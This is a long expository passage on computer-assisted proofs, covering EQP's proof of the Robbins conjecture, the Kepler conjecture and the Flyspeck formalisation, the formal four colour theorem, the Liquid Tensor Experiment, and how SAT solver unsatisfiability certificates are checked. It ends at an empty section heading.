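In ordinary logic, this means that "(x or y) and (x or not y)" is equivalent to x. That is true, so every Boolean algebra obeys the equation. The hard part was proving the reverse, that every Robbins algebra is Boolean. A Robbins algebra is any collection of objects, with operations + and n, that obeys the first two equations and Robbins's. The objects need not be statements and n need not mean "not", so we can't assume familiar rules such as n(n(x)) = x.

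The rule n(n(x)) = x would be enough to settle the conjecture. If we replace x with n(x) in Robbins's equation, we get n(n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y))) = n(x). When we apply n to both sides, the two outermost n's on the left cancel and n(n(x)) on the right becomes x, which leaves Huntington's equation. Without the rule, neither Robbins nor Huntington could find a proof or a counterexample, nor could the students and colleagues to whom the logician Alfred Tarski gave the problem. McCune notes in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Robbins equation* that every finite Robbins algebra is Boolean. Any counterexample would therefore have had to be infinite, and could not be found by searching small algebras.

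### Winker's conditions

Steve Winker learned of the problem from his adviser in 1979. Larry Wos, a mathematician at Argonne, suggested that he look for extra assumptions that would make a Robbins algebra Boolean. Argonne's programs easily proved that any one of several assumptions was enough, including n(n(x)) = x and x + x = x. But each of these had to hold for every element, and nobody could derive any of them from Robbins's equation.

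Winker then found two much weaker assumptions. Using ideas from the programs' searches, he proved by hand that a Robbins algebra is Boolean if it contains even one pair of elements C and D with C + D = C. He also proved that one pair with n(C + D) = n(C) is enough. Applying n to both sides of the first equation gives the second, so the second condition is at least as easy to satisfy.

Such a pair is trivial to find in a Boolean algebra, because D can be "false", but nobody knew whether anything in a Robbins algebra behaved like "false" even once. Still, Winker's work in the early 1980s had reduced the conjecture from proving a law about all elements to writing down two suitable expressions. McCune reports no significant mathematical progress after that until 1996.

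### How EQP searched

McCune gave EQP Robbins's equation and the assumption that no two elements satisfy Winker's second condition. EQP then derived new equations until one contradicted the assumption.

Its main operation was to substitute expressions for the variables in one equation until part of it matched a side of another, and then replace equals with equals. An early step in a readable version of the proof, which A. Mann wrote in 2003 and Wampler-Doty (2026), in *A Complete Proof of the Robbins Conjecture*, formalised in Isabelle, shows how this works. In Robbins's equation, put n(x + y) in place of x and n(x) + y in place of y:

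n( n(n(x + y) + n(x) + y) + n(n(x + y) + n(n(x) + y)) ) = n(x + y)

The part n(n(x + y) + n(n(x) + y)) is the left side of Robbins's equation with x and y exchanged, so it equals y. That leaves

n( n(n(x + y) + n(x) + y) + y ) = n(x + y).

Anyone can check this step, but it is hard to see why a person would think to try it. A program can try a great many such substitutions, and most of McCune's work went into keeping their number manageable.

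One difficulty was the order of terms. In the example, a person sees at once that n(x) + y and y + n(x) are the same sum. A program that treats this as a separate deduction wastes time deriving rearrangements of equations it already has. EQP instead had commutativity and associativity built into its matching and kept a single standard form of each sum. But two sums could then match in an enormous number of ways. Hurd (2004), in *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*, notes that x + x + x and y + z + u + v match in 1,044,569 ways. McCune made EQP use only the simplest matches, which left 139. This restriction could have excluded every proof, so he could have concluded nothing about the conjecture from a failed search.

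When EQP derived an equation between a longer expression and a shorter one, it could replace the longer expression with the shorter one wherever it appeared. Another rule stopped it from working inside expressions that a substitution had just introduced, since it could have made the same deduction earlier. McCune also limited the size of equations, to 70 in the successful run.

That run used one IBM RS/6000 processor and about 30 megabytes of memory. It followed fourteen searches with different settings, which ran for several days each and took about five weeks of processor time in all. Marciszewski (1997), in *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem*, quotes McCune as saying that it was "not a simple matter of giving the conjecture and pushing a button". McCune watched the output, adjusted the settings and ran the program again.

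EQP also found its own proofs that Winker's conditions were sufficient. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Robbins Algebra Lemmas*, it took 1,902 seconds for the first condition and 608,688 seconds, or about a week, for the second. What Winker had proved by hand was thus roughly as hard for the program as the step that made the news.

### The two elements

A later search proved Winker's first condition directly. McCune used that proof in his 1997 paper in the *Journal of Automated Reasoning*. He explains in the companion page, *Solution of the Robbins Problem*, that the second condition was then no longer needed. The same search derived Huntington's equation without using either condition.

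Write 2x for x + x and 3x for x + x + x. In the version that Wampler-Doty formalised, the two elements are C = 2x and D = n(n(3x) + x), where x can be anything. In ordinary logic D would mean "not (not x or x)", which is always false, so D is at least a sensible candidate. Most of the proof goes into establishing two facts about it:

- n(D + n(3x)) = x
- n(n(D + n(3x) + 2x) + n(3x)) = D + 2x

The ending is short. Put 2x in place of x in Robbins's equation, and D + n(3x) in place of y:

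n( n(2x + D + n(3x)) + n(2x + n(D + n(3x))) ) = 2x

Since n(D + n(3x)) equals x, the last part, n(2x + n(D + n(3x))), is n(3x). The left side is then the expression we already know equals D + 2x. So D + 2x = 2x. This is Winker's first condition, so the algebra is Boolean.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in a blog post, *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, that EQP's proof is half a page long and that its substitutions are "so strange that for 60 years no human had found them". Their strangeness probably does explain the delay, since little else in the proof is difficult.

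### Checking the proof and making it readable

"Proofs found by programs are always questionable," McCune wrote, and EQP could not yet produce a detailed record of its reasoning. He therefore used its proof to guide Otter, an older Argonne program, to a proof of the same theorem. Otter used commutativity and associativity as ordinary axioms, so it did not depend on EQP's complicated matching. It also wrote out a detailed proof, which a much simpler program then checked. This checker did the job of a small kernel, since, as McCune pointed out, people could read and scrutinise it.

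EQP, Otter and the checker all came from the same laboratory, but other people checked the proof by hand and with several independent programs, and mathematicians accepted it. *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras* (Grabowski, 2001) later formalised the theorem in the Mizar proof assistant. Anyone could also easily check that the program had proved the right statement by comparing McCune's three equations with the ones Robbins had asked about.

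The proof's steps were hard to follow. Bernd Ingo Dahn published a reorganised version in 1998, and Marciszewski lists a presentation of Otter's proof made with ILF, a system for restructuring the output of automated provers. Brandon Fitelson used mathematical software to help him follow the proof, as the title of his paper, *Using Mathematica to Understand the Computer Proof of the Robbins Conjecture*, indicates.

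Louis Kauffman thought the notation was part of the trouble. In his system, which he introduces through a dialogue in *Box Algebra, Boundary Mathematics*, a box around an expression means "not", and writing two expressions side by side means "or". With round brackets for boxes, Robbins's equation becomes ((x y)(x (y))) = x. Without the plus signs, it is easier to see when one expression contains a copy of another, which most steps in the proof depend on. In *The Robbins problem*, Kauffman (2001) argued that this change made the proof accessible to people, when before it had been accessible only to computers.

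McCune was less optimistic about what people had learned. He wrote in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics that mathematicians and logicians had studied EQP's proofs carefully but gained "little insight into the nature of the problem". As of 2000, every known proof was still based on EQP's. Kauffman and McCune could both be right, because a reader can follow each line in Kauffman's notation and still not know why the substitutions work or how anyone might have thought of them. Thurston saw the same gap between following a proof and understanding it in the four colour theorem, although the whole Robbins proof fits on a page.

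### Why there was less resistance

The *New York Times* reported the result on its front page on 10 December 1996. Gina Kolata wrote that the proof "would have been called creative if a human had thought of it", and Wos called it a sign of "reasoning power". Robbins, who was 81, said he was glad to have lived long enough to see it.

Argonne National Laboratory's staff were pleased but published a list of mistakes in the article, *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times*. The list disputed the claim that earlier conjectures proved by computers had been easy. It also acknowledged that the theorem had only a few theoretical applications and no practical ones that the staff knew of. *breakthrough in AI*, a mailing-list post about the article, described the problem as serious but placed it on the fringe between mathematics and logic.

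Some readers were unmoved. Six days after the article, Dubuque (1996) reposted an old essay comparing chess with mathematics in a newsgroup post, *brute-force vs. intuition*, and wrote that he had nothing to add to it after the new proof. His disagreement was about whether the program had shown anything like intuition, and he could hold that view without doubting the theorem.

The reception was calmer mainly because a sceptic could work through half a page of algebra instead of trusting a long computation. The Department of Energy also stressed how short the proof was, and added that earlier attempts on famous theorems had used special-purpose software while EQP was a general-purpose program. EQP was general-purpose in the sense that McCune did not build the Robbins problem into it. But it handled only equations, and McCune (1997) described it in *EQP 0.9 Users' Guide* as "not really meant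 for wide and general use".

Length only partly explains the difference in reception, because EQP's proof was also open to the complaint that it lacked insight. The Robbins conjecture's lower profile probably helped. Few mathematicians had spent years on it, so few had reason to feel, like the department head who turned Appel and Haken away, that a computer had spoiled a great problem for everyone else.

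### Who solved it?

Accounts of the proof divided the credit differently. On his web page, McCune wrote that EQP had proved the theorem "automatically". TPTP's *Solution of the Robbins Problem*, a page from a library of test problems for theorem provers, names McCune as the solver, "using EQP", and adds that he built on Winker's work. Hurd credits McCune with the theorem and EQP with finding the proof. The newsgroup discussion that Dubuque joined had begun under a subject line about "Larry Wos's achievement", and Argonne noted in its corrections that Wos was not McCune's supervisor. The Department of Energy credited McCune and EQP, but also praised mathematicians for collaborating across borders and using spare computer time around the world. That is hard to reconcile with McCune's account of eight days on one processor.

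Winker was the easiest contributor to overlook. Veroff (2002) notes in *Robbins Algebra* that McCune's proof established conditions that others had already shown to be sufficient. Without those conditions, McCune would have had to aim directly at Huntington's equation. EQP did eventually derive the equation directly, but only after McCune knew which settings worked.

EQP's share of the credit is harder to assess. In the four colour proof, Appel and Haken chose the configurations and the computer tested them. Here McCune chose the settings and the program found the argument, including the pair of elements that nobody had thought of. But EQP used methods that McCune and others had designed, and it could not judge which problems were worth solving. McCune described a computer as "just another colleague, one that is sometimes helpful, but often not".

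### Shalosh B. Ekhad

The combinatorialist Doron Zeilberger had been listing his computer as an author since the late 1980s. He called it Shalosh B. Ekhad, Hebrew for "three B one", after the AT&T 3B1 he was then using, and kept the name when he changed machines. Ekhad is the only author of some papers, including one from 1990 that gives a very short proof of Dixon's theorem, an identity about sums of products of binomial coefficients.

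Such papers could be short because of a method that Zeilberger developed with Herbert Wilf. A simple case is the fact that the numbers in row n of Pascal's triangle add up to 2ⁿ. Let C(n, k) be the kth number in the row, and divide it by 2ⁿ to get F(n, k). We now have to show that the values of F(n, k) in each row add up to 1. The program looks for a second formula, G, that satisfies

F(n + 1, k) − F(n, k) = G(n, k + 1) − G(n, k).

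If we add this up over all k, the terms on the right cancel in pairs and leave 0. So every row has the same total as the one before it, and since row 0 has total 1, every row does. In this example, G(n, k) = −C(n, k − 1)/2ⁿ⁺¹ works, because both sides equal (C(n, k − 1) − C(n, k))/2ⁿ⁺¹. The formula for G is a certificate that a reader can check with ordinary algebra.

Zeilberger said that computers should get credit where it was due, and he accused mathematicians of prejudice in favour of pencil-and-paper proofs. Listing his computer, Ekhad, as a coauthor also helped readers, who could see from the name that a machine had done part of the work.

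There are good objections to listing Ekhad as an author. Zeilberger wrote many of the programs, so a paper by Ekhad alone hides his contribution. Ekhad is also the name of the computer, although the same program would find the same certificate on another machine. And an author has to answer a referee's questions and correct mistakes, which Ekhad could not do. Journals later raised this last objection to listing AI systems as authors.

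The last objection is the most serious, but it applies to authorship and doesn't settle who should get credit for a discovery. McCune separated the two in his 1997 paper, listing himself as the only author but stating in the abstract that EQP found the proof automatically.

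## The Kepler conjecture and the move to proof assistants, 1997 to 2017

A patient reader could work through the program EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture by hand. The proof of the Kepler conjecture that Thomas Hales announced two years later, in August 1998, was far too large for that. The conjecture dates from 1611 and states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Hales (1998) wrote in an email headed *Kepler conjecture* that the papers ran to well over 250 pages and the code and data took up more than 3 gigabytes. Twelve referees spent about four years on the proof and still could not certify it. Hales then set out to write a formal proof. Georges Gonthier, who was writing one for the four colour theorem, finished first.

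### From infinitely many balls to a few neighbours

The pyramid packing fills π/√18 of space, or about 74.05%. A packing of all space has infinitely many balls, so a proof needs some way to bound the density near one ball at a time. The obvious way is to give each ball a cell made up of all the points closer to its centre than to any other ball's centre. In the pyramid packing, every ball fills the same 74.05% of its cell. The conjecture would follow if no ball in any packing could fill more of its cell than that.

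Twelve balls can surround another so that its cell is a regular dodecahedron. The ball fills about 75.47% of that cell, which is more than the conjectured maximum density for a whole packing. Regular dodecahedra don't fit together to fill space, so a whole packing can't be this dense, but a proof has to offset each dense cell against the wasted space near it. László Fejes Tóth proposed a way of averaging neighbouring cells in 1953, and later suggested that computers might help with the resulting problem. Jeffrey Lagarias, the editor of Hales and Ferguson (2011), *The Kepler Conjecture*, estimates in one of its chapters that such a problem involves about 40 balls. Each ball has three coordinates, so there are about 120 variables, too many for general optimisation methods.

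Hales worked with Samuel Ferguson, his graduate student at the University of Michigan. They chose a more complicated way of dividing space because it let them split the calculation into smaller pieces. They scored each possible arrangement of balls around a central ball, and showed that any packing denser than the pyramid packing would contain an arrangement whose score was too high. The rest of the proof rules out such arrangements.

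### Graphs, linear programs and inequalities

This part of the proof needed three kinds of computation. The first was a list of graphs, which are networks of dots and lines. An arrangement of balls can be turned into a graph by drawing a dot for each ball near the central one and joining two dots if their balls are close together. Hales proved that if an arrangement scored too high, its graph would satisfy a long list of conditions, and he called graphs that satisfy them "tame". A program then listed every tame graph. The original list had more than 5,000.

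The second computation had to show that no arrangement with too high a score could produce any of these graphs. The lengths and angles in an arrangement obey complicated nonlinear conditions, so Hales replaced them with simpler linear ones. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) give a small example in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. Suppose that x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. Write y for x² and ignore how y depends on x, except that y must be at least 4. Then x + y must be both at least 6 and at most 3, which is impossible. Ignoring the connection can only add solutions, so the original conditions have no solution either.

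Linear programming can test a system of linear conditions like this. Hales reports in *Sphere Packings in 3 Dimensions* that the 1998 proof used about 100,000 linear programs, each with perhaps 200 variables and 1,000 constraints. These programs eliminated all but three of the tame graphs, he explains in *A computer verification of the Kepler conjecture*. Two of these belong to the pyramid packing and an equally dense alternative, and Ferguson wrote a separate paper on the third.

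In the third computation, Hales and Ferguson proved about a thousand inequalities involving lengths, angles and volumes, with up to six variables each. They used interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges of numbers and always rounds the ends outwards. Testing many individual values would not have been enough, because an inequality could fail between them and computers round their answers.

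For example, suppose we want to prove that x − arctan x is positive whenever x is between 1 and 2. In that range arctan x is at most 1.108, so the difference is at least 1 − 1.108, or −0.108. This bound is negative and proves nothing. But we can cut the range in half:

- From 1 to 1.5, arctan x is at most 0.983, so the difference is at least 0.017.
- From 1.5 to 2, arctan x is at most 1.108, so the difference is at least 0.392.

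The difference is therefore positive throughout. With six variables, the number of pieces can become enormous. Hales and Ferguson reduced this number by also calculating how fast each function could change. In the example, x − arctan x is at least 0.517 at the midpoint, and bounds on its derivatives show that it can't fall by more than 0.409 from there, which proves the inequality without any cutting.

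### Twelve referees

The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, invited Hales to submit the proof. According to Rachel Thomas's *Welcome to the maths lab* (2004), Robert MacPherson, one of the journal's editors, said they had hoped to build confidence in computer-assisted proofs by checking this one completely. "We failed," he added. The editors had reason to be careful, because Wu-Yi Hsiang had announced a proof of the same conjecture in 1990 and Hales had published counterexamples to parts of Hsiang's proof.

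The editors appointed a panel of twelve referees, when one to three is usual. Gábor Fejes Tóth, László's son, led the panel, which began work in 1999 and did most of its checking in a seminar in Budapest. The referees reconstructed the reasoning behind the proof, tested particular claims and ran some experiments of their own. They could not read all the code. Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009), in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, count well over 50,000 lines of Hales's programs and 137,000 lines of Ferguson's. The manuscript's notation also varied from paper to paper, which made checking harder. Hales and Ferguson had not wanted to spend another year rewriting it.

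Fejes Tóth eventually reported that the referees were 99% certain that the proof was correct but could not certify it. The figure was their impression and had not been calculated. MacPherson described the outcome at a Royal Society meeting in 2004: "Everywhere they looked it was just as Hales said," but there was too much to check in full. He quoted Ian Stewart's remark that Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem resembles *War and Peace* and Hales's proof resembles a telephone directory. The comparison helps explain why four years of successful spot checks did not settle the matter. A reader following a novel's plot may notice a missing chapter, but finding a thousand telephone numbers correct gives little indication of whether the next one is.

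The editors of *Annals of Mathematics* first planned to print Hales's paper with a warning that parts of it had proved impossible to check. By November 2004 they had decided to print the human argument and leave the computations to a more specialised journal. *Annals* published the 121-page paper in 2005 (volume 162, issue 3), and *Discrete & Computational Geometry* published the detailed proof in six papers in 2006.

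### The *Annals* policy

Annals of Mathematics also changed its policy. In the current version, on the journal's *Editorial Board* page, the editors offer to consider computer-assisted proofs of "exceptionally important mathematical theorems". Referees check the human part, which reduces the problem to one a computer can handle, as they would any other paper. The computer part "may not be checked line-by-line". Instead, the journal examines the authors' precautions against mistakes, such as interval arithmetic to control rounding, consistency checks to catch programming errors, and repeated calculations in case the machine fails.

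The editors also mention "surveyable" code, but they ask for less than Tymoczko did when he applied the word to proofs. They mean that an interested person can readily check that the code essentially does what the authors claim. Authors have to supply the code, its documentation and its output, which the journal keeps online.

Hales and Ferguson had already taken several of these precautions, such as writing separate programs for the inequalities in different programming languages and comparing the results. Precautions make errors less likely, but readers are still in roughly the same position as the twelve referees, fairly sure of the proof but unable to check everything. The American Mathematical Society took a similar approach in its *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017), which asked that independent researchers be able to examine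 all relevant calculations and left more detailed standards to each field.

According to Rachel Thomas, the *Annals* now regarded the computer part of a proof as something like a scientific experiment, and hoped that others would prove the same theorems by different methods. That sounds like Tymoczko's claim that the four colour theorem had made mathematics partly empirical. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, accepts that people have to take such proofs somewhat on faith, but denies that this makes mathematics empirical. He points out that nobody accepted the extensive calculations supporting the Riemann hypothesis as a proof. The distinction is fair, because those calculations left infinitely many cases untested, whereas Hales's programs, if they worked properly, had covered every case.

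### Two new proofs of the four colour theorem

Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published their own proof of the four colour theorem in 1997, after giving up on checking Appel and Haken's. It uses 633 configurations, fewer than half as many as the original, and 32 rules for moving charge between countries, compared with Appel and Haken's 487. They adapted their rules from a method of Jean Mayer, who had refereed that part of the original proof. They also confirmed Heesch's conjecture that one need not look beyond the neighbours of a country's neighbours to find a reducible configuration. This let them avoid configurations large enough to wrap around and meet themselves, which had caused Appel and Haken much trouble.

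Robertson and colleagues used a machine-readable format to write out their argument that the set of configurations was unavoidable. A person could check this argument in a few months, and a computer in a few minutes. Showing that the configurations were reducible still required a computer, though even the largest normally took less than a minute. The whole proof needed fewer than 3,000 lines of C. That made it much easier to check than Hales's proof, but a sceptic still had to read the code and trust the compiler.

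Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, removed the need to trust the C programs. He began by working with Benjamin Werner on the reducibility tests. Gonthier wrote a program for these tests in the proof assistant Coq, and proved in Coq that any configuration that passed was reducible. Coq then ran the program on all 633 configurations.

He then formalised the rest of the proof, including facts about maps that people simply see in a drawing. To do this, he replaced drawings with hypermaps. A hypermap is a finite set with three rearrangements that, carried out one after another, return every element to its starting place. For a map, the set can contain the two ends of every border. One rearrangement exchanges the two ends of a border, another moves around a junction, and the third moves around a country. By following these rearrangements, a program can count the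 borders, junctions and countries, then use Euler's formula to decide whether a connected map fits on a flat surface.

Gonthier completed the formal proof of the four colour theorem by 2005. Its final statement is about maps in the ordinary plane, so readers could recognise the theorem without learning about hypermaps.

### How a kernel earns trust

Gonthier's readers still had to trust Coq's kernel. A small example in Lean illustrates what a kernel does. It proves that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true:

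```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line states the theorem. The letters p and q stand for any two statements, ∧ means "and", and h is an assumed proof of p ∧ q. The statement we have to prove comes after the last colon.

The second line is the proof. Since h proves p ∧ q, the kernel can treat h.right as a proof of q and h.left as a proof of p. The rule And.intro takes a proof of one statement and a proof of another, in that order, and produces a proof of the first "and" the second, which here is q ∧ p. The kernel checks that this matches the first line and accepts the theorem. If we had written h.left before h.right, the result would have been a proof of p ∧ q, and the kernel would have rejected it, although most people would hardly notice the difference.

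The kernel would apply the same rules no matter who had written the second line. A proof of half a million lines has far more steps, but each is about as simple as these.

HOL Light, which Hales chose for most of his project, protects its theorems slightly differently. Its kernel has ten rules of inference and three axioms, and is only a few hundred lines of code. The programming language lets only the kernel create an object of the type "theorem", so the kernel has to carry out every step of a proof.

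Errors in the kernel would still matter, and kernels have occasionally had them. Several people have examined HOL Light's kernel closely, and its author, John Harrison, formally verified it. Mark Adams recorded the steps of the main part of Hales's formal proof and ran them through the kernel of a separate system, HOL Zero, so an error in that part would have to get past both kernels to go unnoticed.

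### Flyspeck

Hales announced the Flyspeck project in January 2003, before the *Annals* had published his paper. He found the name by expanding FPK, for "Formal Proof of Kepler". In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) recalls that the project grew out of frustration and that he wanted to "bypass the referees". He predicted that it would take about twenty years of one person's work, and afterwards he estimated that it had.

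The official account has 22 authors, most of whom worked in groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi. They could divide the work easily because the formal statement of a lemma specified exactly what to prove, and it did not matter who proved it or how.

Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow in Munich used Isabelle to prove that the list of tame graphs was complete. The team did everything else in HOL Light, although Roland Zumkeller had started on the inequalities in Coq. Alexey Solovyev completed the linear programs and the inequalities.

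Hales reworked the 1998 proof for the formalization. As he filled in its details, the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal introduced a different way of dividing space, which Hales adopted. It made the written argument much shorter and the computations longer. The final text was about 300 pages, but the list of tame graphs grew to 18,762, and the program had to go through about two billion graphs to produce it.

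The linear programs were relatively easy to check because they come with good certificates. Suppose we want to show that these three conditions can't all hold:

- x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15
- x + y ≤ 6
- x ≥ 5

Multiplying the second condition by 1.42 and adding it to the first cancels the y terms and leaves 2.42x ≤ 11.67. So x is less than 4.83, which contradicts the third condition. Finding the right multipliers may take a complicated program, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. Solovyev used ordinary software to find the multipliers and HOL Light to do the arithmetic. Verifying all 43,078 linear programs took about 15 hours.

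The inequalities took far longer. HOL Light's kernel cannot check the processor's own arithmetic, so HOL Light had to prove every addition or multiplication as a small theorem. Hales's ordinary programs checked the inequalities in about 10 hours. The formal version, which the team split into more than 23,000 pieces, took about 5,000 processor-hours on Microsoft's cloud in July and August 2014. That October, Radboud University in the Netherlands repeated the work in about 9,370 processor-hours and got identical results.

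Flyspeck was complete in August 2014, once the inequalities were done. *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* published the official account in 2017. In the publisher's release, *Mathematicians deliver formal proof of Kepler Conjecture* (2017), Henry Cohn, an editor of the journal, said the earlier situation had been unsatisfactory because the proof had seemed beyond the mathematical community's ability to check thoroughly.

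While preparing the text for formalisation, the team found that one argument in the original proof was incomplete because it assumed that certain regions were simple polygons. Hales and five colleagues published a new argument to fill the gap. The team also corrected hundreds of small errors. Bauer and Nipkow's work exposed a bug in the program that listed the graphs. The bug had not affected the 1998 list, but it had caused the program to miss two graphs in an early draft of the revised proof. A missed graph is a possible counterexample that nobody has ruled out, and the referees had been unable to exclude errors of this kind.

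The team formalised the revised proof, so Hales and colleagues do not claim that the original papers or programs were free of errors. Flyspeck confirmed Kepler's conjecture without showing that the twelve referees would have been right to approve the proof Hales had sent them.

### What was left to trust

Before Flyspeck, anyone who accepted the theorem had to trust a very large collection of programs, the computers' rounding, hundreds of pages of geometry and the referees' stamina. Flyspeck removed the need to trust most of these, but readers still had to trust the proof assistants' kernels and the machines that ran them, and to confirm that the formal theorem matched Kepler's conjecture.

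Hales made this statement check as easy as he could. The formal theorem describes balls of radius 1 by their centres, which must be at least 2 apart. It states that for every such packing there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1, the number of centres within a distance r of the origin is at most

πr³/√18 + cr².

Dividing the bound by r³ shows why this is the Kepler conjecture. A container of radius r has r³ times the volume of one ball, so the number of balls divided by r³ is essentially the density. The bound becomes π/√18 + c/r, and c/r shrinks towards zero as the container grows. The team also proved simple facts about the square root, π, distance and other terms in the statement, as evidence that their formal definitions were the usual ones.

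The connections between systems were a greater worry. HOL Light assumes the theorem about tame graphs that was proved in Isabelle, and somebody translated its statement by hand. Hales calls this the "weakest link" in the project. Isabelle had also checked the list of graphs by turning logical definitions into an ordinary program and running it. This is much faster than taking every step through the kernel, but it requires trust in the compiler and in the translation from definitions to program. Coq's kernel can run programs itself, as it did for Gonthier, but this makes it more complicated than HOL Light's kernel and so leaves more to trust.

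Flyspeck did less for people who wanted to understand the theorem. When Hales announced the project, Pierre Deligne, who had checked Voevodsky's lemma by hand, said that he believed a proof if he understood it. Half a million lines of HOL Light could not give him that understanding. But people had devised the strategy, and as Gamburd notes, one person could still explain it to another. Hales's book *Dense Sphere Packings*, the blueprint for the formal proof, explains it at length.

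### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

The four colour and Kepler proofs contained computations that nobody could check by hand. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the two mathematicians who had rejected Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture, asked for a formal check of one of his own theorems. Its proof, by contrast, used no computer. He and Dustin Clausen were rebuilding parts of analysis, the study of limits and continuous functions, with methods from algebra. Much of this work depended on the theorem, which concerns what they called liquid vector spaces. It states that a family of Ext groups, which measure possible obstructions, are always zero.

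Scholze explained his reasons in a post on the Xena blog. He had spent much of 2019 on the proof and still had small doubts about it. Study groups around the world were reading his and Clausen's work, but as far as he knew, they had all stopped before this proof. He expected people to use the theorem without reading the argument, so a mistake might go unnoticed. He also admitted he had sometimes been persuasive when he was wrong, and that leading mathematicians had once approved a proof of his that turned out to have a fatal error. Voevodsky had given a similar account of how his own errors survived, but others had already found those errors.

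The blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), on the history of Lean, says Scholze wanted to convince himself that the result was correct. One reader objected that the "experiment" in the project's name was a test of whether Lean could handle current research. Scholze's post supports both readings. Proof assistants had mostly checked older theorems or proofs that depended on large computations, and it was not obvious that Lean could check such abstract new work.

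Johan Commelin led a group of volunteers who wrote the proof in Lean. By the end of May 2021 they had checked the technical theorem at the centre of Scholze's argument, the part that had worried him most. The full result took until July 2022, largely because Mathlib lacked much of the algebra needed even to state it. The group also tested their definitions on simple examples, as Hales's team had done, so that visitors could see that the formal terms behaved as expected.

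The proof held up. At one point Scholze had overlooked that a set of numbers can have a greatest lower bound but no smallest member, which caused some anxiety but needed only minor changes. Commelin also found a simpler construction to replace one that relied on a difficult result from topology.

The formalisation also helped Scholze understand his own proof. He wrote in June 2021 that when he issued the challenge, he had not understood why the argument worked, or why it had to leave the real numbers for a more complicated system. The volunteers had to formalise a good deal of convex geometry, the study of shapes without dents or holes. While helping them, he saw that the more complicated system turned a non-convex problem about the real numbers into a convex problem about the integers.

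## How a SAT solver's answer is turned into a certificate and checked

The volunteers who checked Scholze's theorem in Lean could start from an argument that a person had written. When a SAT solver reports that a list of clauses has no solution, readers have nothing to check unless it also writes a certificate. Some certificates are nearly 200 terabytes, but the basic method of checking them can be followed by hand on a problem about the numbers 1 to 5.

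### Colouring five numbers

Suppose we want to colour each of the numbers 1 to 5 red or blue so that a, b and c are never all the same colour when a + b = c. We allow a and b to be equal, so 1 + 1 = 2 means 1 and 2 need different colours. This is possible for the numbers 1 to 4, with 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue, but impossible for 1 to 5.

To give the problem to a SAT solver, let x1 mean "1 is red", x2 mean "2 is red", and so on. If a variable is false, the number is blue. Each sum gives two clauses, one for each colour:

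| Sum | Not all blue | Not all red |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 1. x1 or x2 | 2. not x1 or not x2 |
| 2 + 2 = 4 | 3. x2 or x4 | 4. not x2 or not x4 |
| 1 + 3 = 4 | 5. x1 or x3 or x4 | 6. not x1 or not x3 or not x4 |
| 1 + 4 = 5 | 7. x1 or x4 or x5 | 8. not x1 or not x4 or not x5 |
| 2 + 3 = 5 | 9. x2 or x3 or x5 | 10. not x2 or not x3 or not x5 |

We can leave out 1 + 2 = 3, because 1 and 2 already have different colours.

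A solver starts with a guess, say that 1 is red. Then 2 must be blue (clause 2), so 4 must be red (clause 3). Since 1 and 4 are red, 3 must be blue (clause 6) and 5 must be blue (clause 8). But then 2, 3 and 5 are all blue, which breaks clause 9. The guess was wrong, so the solver adds a new clause, "not x1", and writes it as the first line of the certificate.

With 1 blue, the same thing happens with the colours exchanged. The number 2 must be red, 4 blue, and 3 and 5 red, which breaks clause 10. This time the solver has no guess to take back, so it writes the empty clause, which has no parts. A clause is true only if at least one of its parts is true, so the empty clause is always false, and the ten clauses have no solution.

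The whole certificate is therefore "not x1" followed by the empty clause. A checker confirms each line by unit propagation. When all but one part of a clause are false, the last part must be true, so the checker sets it to true and looks for other clauses that now have only one part left. To check "not x1", it assumes the opposite, that x1 is true, and propagates until clause 9 fails. It then accepts "not x1" and adds it to the list of clauses. The empty clause has no parts to assume the opposite of, so the checker starts from "not x1" and propagates until clause 10 fails.

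The checker rejects a wrong line. Suppose someone submits "not x1" for the numbers 1 to 4, which involve only the first six clauses. Propagation from x1 ends with 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue. No clause has failed, so the checker rejects the line. The checker never has to guess, so it is a much simpler program than the solver.

### Wrong answers in solver competitions

Researchers compare SAT solvers in regular competitions, and for years the organisers had no good way to test a claim that a problem had no solution. Le Berre (2002), in *Checking results and outputs*, explained that a solver counted as "buggy" if it reported no solution to a problem that was known to have one, or for which another entrant found one. The organisers excluded buggy solvers from the awards. The results page *SAT 2009 Competition* (SAT Competition, 2009) still warned that "An UNSATISFIABLE answer is not reliable",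 because nobody would notice a wrong one unless another solver found a solution.

Testing a solver on problems with known answers did not remove the risk of wrong answers. *The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge (CSSC)* (2015) describes an experimental entrant, Riss3gExt, that made no mistakes on the test problems with known answers. After the contest, its developer found a bug that had made it report some solvable problems as unsolvable.

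The main competition began to require certificates in its special tracks for unsolvable problems in 2013, and since 2016 every solver in the main track has had to write them. One option was a resolution proof, which builds each new clause by combining two earlier ones. For example, "x or y" and "not x or z" give "y or z". Resolution proofs are easy to check, but the organisers dropped them because no recent entrant had wanted to supply them, according to SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT*. The proofs were too complicated to produce and took up too much space. An earlier page, SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014), reports that every entrant in 2013 had chosen a format based on the check we applied to "not x1".

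### RUP, DRAT and LRAT

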